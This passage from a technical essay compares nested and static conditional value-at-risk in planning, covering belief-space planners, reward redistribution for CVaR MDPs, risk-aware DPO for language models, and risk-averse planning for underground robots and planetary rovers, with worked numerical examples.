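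Nested CVaR is harder to estimate because errors compound across stages, as caution does. Pariente and Indelman prove a bound on their method's error that includes a sum in which an error can grow by a factor of 1/ε at each stage. For ten stages, this sum is 55 at ε = 1 and about 1.2 billion at ε = 0.1, so the bound would be useful only with more than 10²⁰ samples at every node. Actual errors are probably far smaller, but the bound is too loose to guarantee accuracy at the settings they used.

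Hidden states also make the measure depend on what the robot's sensors reveal, even when the danger is the same. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the robot is about to fall into a pit, with a loss of 100, and it can do nothing to prevent the fall. If a sensor reveals the pit just before the fall, the next belief has a loss of 100 with probability 0.1, and nested CVaR at 0.1 is 100. If the sensor reveals nothing, the next belief is certain to be the same as the present one. Its loss is the average over the possible states, so nested CVaR is only 10. This is the earlier problem of two plans that reveal the same losses in different ways, and it matters more here because a robot can often choose where to look.

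### Static CVaR with one more number in the state

Pariente and Indelman chose nested CVaR because they thought it required less computation. They acknowledged that recursive formulas for static CVaR exist, but thought them hard to use in practice. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (Muni, Taboga and colleagues, 2026), published the following month, weakens that argument by showing how to plan backward for static CVaR with a single number added to the state.

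The method starts from Rockafellar and Uryasev's reserve formula. Once the planner has fixed the reserve, she only has to minimise the average shortfall. Bäuerle and Ott showed in 2011 that this is an ordinary planning problem as long as the state records how much of the reserve is left. But in their version, the program receives no signal until the end, when it gets the whole shortfall at once. With an endless horizon, that signal never arrives, and repeated updates from any bounded starting guess lead to a value of zero everywhere, so the values don't help in choosing an action.

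Muni and colleagues count the shortfall as it arises. If the reserve is 10 and the losses are 4, 5, 3 and 2, the total shortfall is 4. The older version counts all of it at the last step, as 0, 0, 0 and 4. The new one counts 0, 0, 2 and 2, because the third loss overruns the reserve by 2 and the fourth adds another 2. The total is the same, but the program now learns immediately which steps added to the shortfall, and repeated updates converge to the right answer from any bounded starting guess. Because the method tracks losses, it also avoids the flaw that Godbout and Durand analysed in planning with a running tail share.

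A computer can't store a value for every possible reserve, so Muni and colleagues use a grid and prove a bound on the resulting error. For example, if no step loses more than 10 and each step counts 90 per cent as much as the one before, a grid of 5,000 levels keeps the error in static CVaR below 0.36/ε. This bound is 0.72 at ε = 0.5 and 7.2 at ε = 0.05. Greater caution therefore requires a finer grid to keep the same bound, but the factor of 1/ε enters only once, whereas it enters the nested planner's guarantee at every stage.

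Muni and colleagues tested the method on a grid where a robot must reach a goal, is penalised 1 for every move and 10 for entering a crater, and sometimes moves in an unintended direction. One calculation with 5,000 levels gave the plans for every tail share from 0.01 to 1. At small tail shares, these plans had a better static CVaR than the plan with the best average, and they entered fewer craters. At a tail share between 0.5 and 0.6, the robot switched from a corridor along the bottom to a longer and safer route. The comparison used static CVaR at the same ε for both kinds of plan, but only one kind was designed to optimise that measure. They did not include a nested plan.

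Their robot's world is small enough to list every state in a table, so we don't yet know whether the method works with neural networks or hidden states. But it does show that nesting makes computation easier but isn't necessary. Pariente and Indelman could in principle have used the same idea. Their tree already has a separate node for every history, and it represents each belief by a set of simulated states, each of which could store its own running cost. For a given reserve, the planner would minimise an ordinary mean. It would have to repeat the search for several reserves within its four seconds, which may or may not take more computation than nesting.

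Anyone who prefers nested CVaR therefore needs a different reason, such as consistency over time. The static plan has the weaknesses of the committed agent. While plenty of the reserve remains, the static objective may not penalize the program for a small loss. Rigter's thesis partly remedies this. It shows that several policies can share the best static CVaR and gives an algorithm that picks the one of these with the best average.

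The new method also makes a fair comparison easier, because one calculation gives the static plans for all tail shares. An experimenter could plot each plan's mean and static CVaR, train nested plans at a range of ε, and see whether any of them lies outside the curve. No nested plan can have a better static CVaR than the best static plan at the same tail share. It is still worth testing whether a nested plan reaches nearly the same tail loss with a better mean, or performs better when the model is wrong, since either might happen.

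### A tail share for every token

Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Developers often tune a model on pairs of answers, using people's preference for one answer in each pair. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, compared with a reference model, which is usually the same model before this tuning. If the tuned model drifts too far from the reference, it may lose abilities. *Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents Ra-DPO, a method meant to limit this drift, in which each token is a stage.

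The only randomness in this problem comes from the model's sampling of tokens. Once the model samples a token, the next state is certain, because it consists of the prompt and the text so far. The tail share here sets how much caution to apply to the model's own random choices, and a developer could reduce that risk directly by making those choices less random.

Zhang and colleagues start from a nested recursion, but their training formula no longer contains one. At each token of an answer, it applies the risk measure to the logarithm of the ratio between the reference model's probabilities and the tuned model's, then adds up the results over the tokens. No risk value becomes the input to another, so caution doesn't compound. The sum resembles Homem-de-Mello and Pagnoncelli's measure, which takes a tail average of each month's cost only once.

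Suppose that the reference model gives three possible next tokens probabilities of 0.9, 0.09 and 0.01, and the tuned model gives them 0.95, 0.049 and 0.001. The average log ratio, known as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is 0.029. CVaR at ε = 0.05 is 0.95, because it averages the log ratio over only the 5 per cent of next tokens, weighted by the reference model's probabilities, whose probabilities fell by the largest factor. The tail share therefore has a clear meaning here, but it doesn't refer to the worst 5 per cent of answers. A harmful answer counts no more than a harmless one if their probabilities changed by the same factor.

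Zhang and colleagues set the risk parameter between 0.95 and 0.99. If this is the confidence level in their definition of CVaR, the tail shares are 0.05 to 0.01. If it is the tail share itself, the measure is almost a mean, and the example gives 0.033 at 0.95. With true nesting, the two readings would differ enormously, but neither would be mild. Over an answer of 200 tokens, a tail share of 0.05 at each token would let the adversary multiply a probability by up to 10²⁶⁰, and even a tail share of 0.95 would allow a factor of about 28,000. Keeping the combined factor at 20 would require a tail share of 0.985 at each token, and that share would have to change with the length of the answer.

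Ease of computation isn't a reason to nest here either. Zhang and colleagues say that nested measures are difficult to compute in this setting, partly because people judge only complete answers and the program gets no reward for single tokens. They solve this by including the whole text so far in the state. But that state already contains everything needed for static CVaR, including any accumulated reward.

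Experiments with Ra-DPO on film reviews and assistant dialogues used small models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. Ra-DPO usually predicted people's preferences at least as well as TDPO, a method that penalises the KL divergence token by token, and it drifted less from the reference model. In a test of answer quality that corrects for length, the two versions of Ra-DPO won 53.9 and 55.7 per cent of comparisons, against 53.0 and 52.2 for the two versions of TDPO and 44.7 for DPO.

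Zhang and colleagues measured drift by the KL divergence, which is an average, so the results don't show whether the method prevents rare but large changes. The methods also weren't equally strict, because at the same coefficient a tail average is a heavier penalty than a mean, about 33 times heavier in the example at ε = 0.05. Ra-DPO limited drift most effectively at small coefficients, as one would expect if part of its advantage came simply from a heavier penalty. A fairer test would raise TDPO's coefficient until both methods drift equally and then compare their answers. The tests also left out RA-RLHF, an existing method that applies a static risk measure to whole answers and would have been the natural comparison.

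Rojas and Lee (2025), in *Ergodic Risk Measures*, recommend one-step tail averages as an alternative to both static and nested measures for programs that never stop learning. Their program minimises the long-run average of the CVaR of each step's result. In one experiment, it chose repeatedly between two states with different rewards, and it correctly changed its choice when they moved the tail share from near 1 to near 0. They did not test a nested program.

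Time consistency allows new observations to change which prospect looks riskier, contrary to their case against nesting. Suppose one bet loses 8 if a coin shows tails, and another loses 7 if it shows heads. At ε = 1/2, nested CVaR ranks the first bet as riskier before the toss and the second as riskier after the coin shows heads. Time consistency restricts the earlier ranking only when the later rankings agree for every possible observation.

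One-step averages don't reflect how losses accumulate, though they do have a plain meaning, as Rojas and Lee claim. For example, two machines might each have a loss of 1 on 5 per cent of steps, with the bad steps coming at random in the first machine and in unbroken blocks of 100 in the second. At ε = 0.05, the one-step CVaR is 1 for both, but over a block of 100 steps, static CVaR is about 10 for the first machine and 100 for the second.

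## Robots whose failures cannot be undone

A program in simulation can crash thousands of times and start again, but a robot that rolls over in a cave or on Mars may not get a second attempt. It also has to make a series of decisions with nobody at hand to help. This looks like the natural setting for nested CVaR. Some roboticists have argued for it on principle, and others have used it on robots underground.

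### A deposit for every robot

*How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* (Majumdar and Pavone, 2017) begins with the two measures that roboticists use most, the average cost and the worst case. The average cost hides disasters, so knowing that a car does not crash on average would reassure few passengers. A car that must never crash "would never leave the garage", so the worst case is too strict.

To find something in between, they imagine an agency that certifies robots and makes each owner deposit enough money to cover the costs the robot may run up. The risk value is the size of the deposit. They propose six rules for a sensible deposit. Four are the properties of a coherent measure. The fifth is that an owner gets no discount for running two robots together if both always do badly at the same time. The sixth, law invariance, is that two tasks with the same distribution of costs need the same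 deposit. Every measure that obeys all six rules is a weighted average of CVaRs at different tail shares.

Many robot planners add the variance of the cost to its mean, and minimizing this sum can lead a robot to choose a controller that is sometimes worse and never better. Suppose one controller costs 1, 2, 3 or 4 with equal probability, and another costs 2 whenever the first costs 1 and otherwise costs the same. The mean plus variance is 3.75 for the first and about 3.44 for the second, so the robot picks the second.

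For tasks with several steps, Majumdar and Pavone add time consistency as a requirement. They give an example of a robot that violates it. The robot uses static CVaR at ε = 2/3 and accepts a task only if the CVaR is zero or less. At the start, it rejects a task that it would accept one step later in either of the two states it could reach.

The following numbers produce this pattern. With probability 1/2, the robot enters a state where the task costs nothing. Otherwise it enters a second state, where the task costs 2 with probability 1/3 and earns 2 with probability 2/3. The worst two thirds of outcomes in the second state are split equally between costing 2 and earning 2, so CVaR is 0 in both states. At the start, the worst two thirds consist of the 1/6 chance of costing 2 and the 1/2 chance of costing nothing, so CVaR is 0.5.

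Majumdar and Pavone therefore recommend nesting, using a measure that obeys the six rules at each step. They concede that the result is harder to interpret than a measure of the total cost, and leave open whether this difficulty can be avoided.

Majumdar and Pavone's recommendation also has a drawback that they do not mention. The nested deposit breaks their sixth rule, law invariance, for the task as a whole, since the clustered and spread plans have the same distribution but values of 6 and 5. Kupper and Schachermayer had already settled much of the open question in 2009 by proving that, apart from the mean and the maximum, only entropic risk is both consistent and law-invariant. Entropic risk fails three of the six rules in Majumdar and Pavone's table.

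### STEP underground

Fan, Otsu and colleagues (2021), in *STEP*, describe a planner for robots that cross rubble, caves and abandoned tunnels. The robot builds a map from laser scans and gives each cell a cost, which reflects the danger of hitting something, tipping over, slipping or meeting too high a step. The cost is uncertain because the sensors are noisy and the robot does not know its own position exactly. The planner looks for a short path with a low nested CVaR, J. Fan and colleagues treat the costs along the path as independent and normally distributed, with mean μₖ and standard deviation σₖ at the k-th position. Each CVaR then adds a fixed multiple of one standard deviation, and the nesting collapses into a sum:

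J = μ₀ + (μ₁ + bσ₁) + (μ₂ + bσ₂) + … + (μₙ + bσₙ).

The multiple b is 0.11 at ε = 0.95 and 2.06 at ε = 0.05. (Fan and colleagues state the confidence level, 1 − ε.)

This makes J much easier to interpret than most nested values. A sum of CVaRs is never lower than the CVaR of the sum, and the two are equal if all the costs rise and fall together. J is therefore the static CVaR that the whole path would have if the costs of all its cells did so. A single position error that shifts the whole map could come close to making every cell turn out worse than expected at once.

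STEP also hardly tests the compounding that makes nested CVaR controversial. Because STEP treats costs as independent, Homem-de-Mello and Pagnoncelli's measure, which takes each tail average only once, gives the same sum, and a robot using that measure would choose the same paths.

Fan and colleagues compared tail shares (ε) from about 0.95 to 0.05 in 50 simulations with random maps and a goal 8 metres away. With ε near 1, the robot usually took shorter paths, and at 0.05 it made long detours through safer ground. The simulations assumed that the robot knew its position and followed its path perfectly. Fan and colleagues plotted path lengths and the highest risk on each path, but gave no failure rate.

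In the field, a wheeled robot explored two levels of an abandoned subway, an area of about 200 by 100 metres. A four-legged robot walked 420 metres through a lava tube in 24 minutes and reached every goal that the exploration software set. *STEP* (Dixit, Fan and colleagues, 2023) describes an extended version used in the final of the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a contest for underground robots. It reports that the robots planned safe paths through difficult sections, including a cluttered warehouse, a narrow cave opening and a passage full of pipes and debris.

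These runs show that a robot can compute such plans fast enough to use them. They can't show how much the caution helped, because they include neither a count of falls, needless stops and refused passages nor a second planner on the same course.

The maps do show where caution would restrict the robot. STEP treats any cell whose own CVaR exceeds a limit as an obstacle. As Fan and colleagues lowered ε in the subway, narrow openings closed on the map, obstacles grew, and unexplored ground was rated as riskier. Some of these changes reversed as the robot came closer and collected more sensor data. If every candidate path leads to a collision, the robot brakes as hard as it can.

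A robot that rejects every path as too risky cannot move, so STEP also has rules for relaxing its caution. According to Dixit and colleagues, if the robot is in a zone it classifies as lethal, it picks a nearby safe goal and raises the risk it will accept, repeatedly if necessary, until it finds a path. If its wheels get stuck, it wiggles them as if driving in a figure of eight, and if that fails, the mission ends.

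These rules are sensible, but they weaken the case for nesting, because a plan made at ε = 0.05 is consistent only if the robot will still use 0.05 later. Much like the committed agent in the decision tree, STEP becomes bolder after bad luck, because staying put in a lethal zone is also dangerous.

### Plans for a rover

Mohamadreza Ahmadi and co-authors studied nested risk for planetary rovers in a series of papers. Large teams now write detailed sequences of commands for spacecraft. A distant rover would have to make more decisions itself, using maps that give the slope of the ground only as a range. The papers' objective is the backward recursion for nested CVaR in a Markov decision process, with a discount factor that makes later costs count a little less.

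Ahmadi, Ono and colleagues (2019), in *Risk-Averse Planning Under Uncertainty*, apply nested conditional value-at-risk to a rover that can't observe its state directly. No algorithm can find the best plan for every such problem, so they limit the controller's memory and improve the controller step by step. They test tail shares of 0.9 and 0.1 on a 10-by-10 grid with 15 obstacles. A plan that minimized average cost took shorter paths than the risk-averse plans. *Risk-Averse Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, a 2021 paper on the same approach, reports "significantly lower collision rates" in simulated navigation with coherent risk measures. *Risk-Aware Robotics*, a 2024 survey, still describes this kind of planning as promising but limited, and expects more practical methods.

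In *Constrained Risk-Averse Markov Decision Processes* (2020), Ahmadi, Rosolia and colleagues add limits on other quantities, such as fuel, and use nested risk measures for those too. They suggest that a rover would then respect its fuel limit even in the worst probabilistic scenarios. But their method calculates a lower bound on the best attainable risk, while a guarantee requires an upper bound on the risk of the plan the rover actually follows.

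When the objective is to reach a goal at the lowest total cost, nested CVaR can make a robot refuse to act. Suppose a rover must climb onto a ledge. Each attempt costs 1 and fails with probability 0.1, leaving the rover where it was. On average it needs 1.11 attempts, and static CVaR at ε = 0.1 is 2.11. Nested CVaR at ε = 0.5 doubles the failure probability to 0.2, giving a value of 1.25. At ε = 0.1, it raises that probability to 1, so the value is infinite. A discount factor of 0.95 reduces the value to 20, which is the discounted cost of failing forever. If the rover could then give up for a penalty of 15, it would do so without trying, even though each attempt has a 90% chance of success.

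### Three reasons to nest

Suppose a rover can cross a gully or a ridge. The gully has the same odds as machine B. The rover slips with probability 0.02 at each of three moves and is lost only if it slips at all three. On the ridge, it makes ten moves, each with a 0.0002 chance of a fatal fall. The loss is 1 if the rover is lost and 0 otherwise.

| | Gully | Ridge |
|---|---|---|
| Actual probability of losing the rover | 0.000008 | 0.002 |
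| Static CVaR, ε = 0.05 | 0.00016 | 0.040 |
| Nested CVaR, ε = 0.05 at each move | 0.064 | 0.039 |
| Nested CVaR, ε = 0.5 at each move | 0.000064 | 0.004 |
| Nested CVaR over two phases, ε = 0.05 for each | 0.0032 | 0.040 |

At ε = 0.05, the nested rover takes the ridge, where it is 250 times as likely to be lost.

One reason to accept such a choice is that a robot replans constantly, and nesting stops it from setting out on a route that it will later abandon. Turning back wastes time and power. But nesting prevents this only if the tail share, the model and the final goal stay the same, and STEP shows how readily engineers change the tail share when a robot is in trouble.

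Losing the rover is irreversible, which justifies giving that loss a very high cost but doesn't by itself justify nesting. On the ridge, where a single slip is fatal, the nested and static values are almost equal. Nesting adds caution in the gully, where the rover still has two chances after its first slip.

Irreversibility matters more for how a rover behaves after bad luck. A committed rover can become risk-neutral just when its destruction has become likely, as in the decision tree, while a nested rover stays as cautious as before. A rover also can't learn from its fatal falls. It can improve its estimate of how often its wheels slip by counting slips, but its estimate of the chance of the last, fatal step doesn't improve.

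The strongest reason to use nested risk is that the model may be wrong in a different way at each place. Sopasakis, Schuurmans and Patrinos (2019), in *Risk-averse risk-constrained optimal control*, interpret nested risk this way, with a separate set of possible probabilities at each node of the scenario tree. This interpretation suits a rover better than a machine that uses the same component three times, because slope and loose stones vary from one patch of ground to the next.

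On this reading, the nested values in the table are the probabilities of losing the rover if every slip is 20 times as likely as the map indicates. In that case, the ridge is safer. The two routes are equally dangerous when the true probabilities are about 16 times the estimates, so the rover should take the gully if an engineer can rule out errors that large, and the ridge otherwise.

### Three reasons not to

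The ledge and the long detours in STEP's simulations illustrate the first objection, that a robot using nested conditional value-at-risk may stop or waste time. Stopping can also be dangerous. A stationary car on a motorway is a hazard, and a rover that waits too long may run out of power. If the planner leaves these dangers out of the losses, the robot will stand still too readily.

The second objection is that caution depends on the length of a step, because the nested value of gradual random variation grows as the steps get shorter. Take a path of 16 cells in STEP, each with a mean cost of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. At ε = 0.05, J is 16 + 16 × 2.06, or about 49. Splitting each cell in two, while keeping the mean and variance of the whole path the same, raises J to about 63. A robot offered a detour with a sure cost of 55 would therefore go straight on with the coarse map but take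 the detour with the fine one. This is much less of a problem for sudden falls, because their nested value approaches a limit as the steps shrink.

The third objection concerns certification. An agency that accepted any route with a nested value below 0.05 would reject the gully and approve the ridge. It couldn't recover the failure probability by dividing the nested value by 20, as it could with static CVaR. For machine A, this division would give 0.0092, below the true probability of 0.00996.

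The nested value does give a weaker guarantee when the loss is 1 for failure and 0 otherwise. The probability of failure then can't exceed the nested value, as long as no true one-step probability is more than 1/ε times the modelled one. This guarantee doesn't hold for a combined cost such as STEP's, which assigns no fixed penalty to losing the robot. STEP's limit on single cells doesn't replace it. If costs are normally distributed and ε = 0.05, a cell whose conditional value-at-risk is exactly at the limit has a 2 per cent chance of a cost above the limit, and a path of 20 such independent cells has a 33 per cent chance of at least one cost above it.

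### Keeping some of the caution

A planner can use a milder risk level at each step. At ε = 0.5, the nested rover chooses the gully and will attempt the ledge, which addresses much of the complaint about stopping and detours. But a single fatal slip now counts only double, compared with twenty times under static CVaR at 0.05, and the rover is protected only against probability estimates that are too low by up to a factor of two. The planner also has to choose ε again whenever the step length changes, and the nested value still doesn't give a failure probability.

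She can instead nest over a few phases of the mission, such as the drive to a crater, the descent and the return. Within each phase the robot applies CVaR once, to the risk value at the end of that phase. This answers the second objection, because the number of phases doesn't depend on the control frequency. It also limits the compounding. In the table, two phases are enough to make the rover prefer the gully, wherever the boundary falls between its three slips.

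Phases also fit Majumdar and Pavone's deposit better, because an agency might review a deposit before each descent but is unlikely to do so every time a wheel turns. The boundaries between phases should therefore fall where something can change, such as when the rover next contacts its operators. Within a phase, the robot has to keep to its plan or risk inconsistency, and the combined value still doesn't give a failure probability.

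Static CVaR with commitment goes further because its value doesn't depend on how often the robot replans. When failure is the only loss, the value is the failure probability divided by ε, capped at 1. This answers the objections about step length and certification, and the robot avoids detours that only compounding would justify. Commitment is also easier for a robot than for a person, since its program can store the remaining reserve, as in Muni and colleagues' method. A rover that carries out a sequence of commands from Earth is already committed in this sense. The method still makes the robot bold after bad luck and protects it only weakly against errors that recur at every step. An operator who takes over halfway may also refuse to continue a plan that looks reckless from the robot's current state.

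The most direct way to answer the certifier is to set an explicit limit on the probability of failure. With a limit of 0.001, the rover may cross the gully but not the ridge, no matter how finely its software divides the route. Majumdar and Pavone consider such limits suitable for events that either happen or don't, like collisions, but not for costs that vary widely in size, because the limit doesn't account for how far a cost exceeds the threshold.

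The robot also has to keep track of how much of the limit remains. If it reset the limit to 0.001 before each of ten legs, its chance of failure over the mission could reach almost 1 per cent. Chow and Pavone (2015), in *A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control*, address this problem by deriving a "risk-to-go", the part of the limit that remains for the rest of the task, for risk measures that are time consistent. The mean is one of these, and a failure probability is the mean of a loss that is 1 if the robot fails and 0 otherwise, so the method should also work for a limit on failure probability.

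The limit still has two weaknesses. A plan can use up the whole limit on one unlikely branch where the rover is certain to be destroyed. The limit also depends on an accurate model. The estimated chance of losing the rover in the gully is 0.000008, well within the limit, but if the true chance of a slip is 0.4, the rover is lost 6.4 per cent of the time.

A planner can address that last point by applying the nested measure only to the limit on failure. The rover would minimise its average time and fuel while keeping the nested value of failure below a ceiling. Sopasakis and colleagues similarly describe risk limits as limits on an average whose probabilities are uncertain. The tail share ε then has a definite meaning, because 1/ε is the largest factor by which the engineers think a one-step probability could be too low. If they think that factor is five, they set ε = 0.2. The nested value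 is then 0.001 for the gully and 0.01 for the ridge, so only the gully meets a ceiling of 0.005.

This arrangement keeps ordinary variation in time and fuel from causing detours, and it gives a number that a certifier can use. It doesn't solve the step-length problem when failure comes from slow drift, such as a position error that builds up until the robot leaves its path. If each move has at least an ε chance of failure, the adversary can still make failure certain, so the robot stays in the garage. No tail share can protect against a danger that the model leaves out. For example, Dixit and colleagues say that STEP does not predict falling debris or rubble that shifts under the robot.
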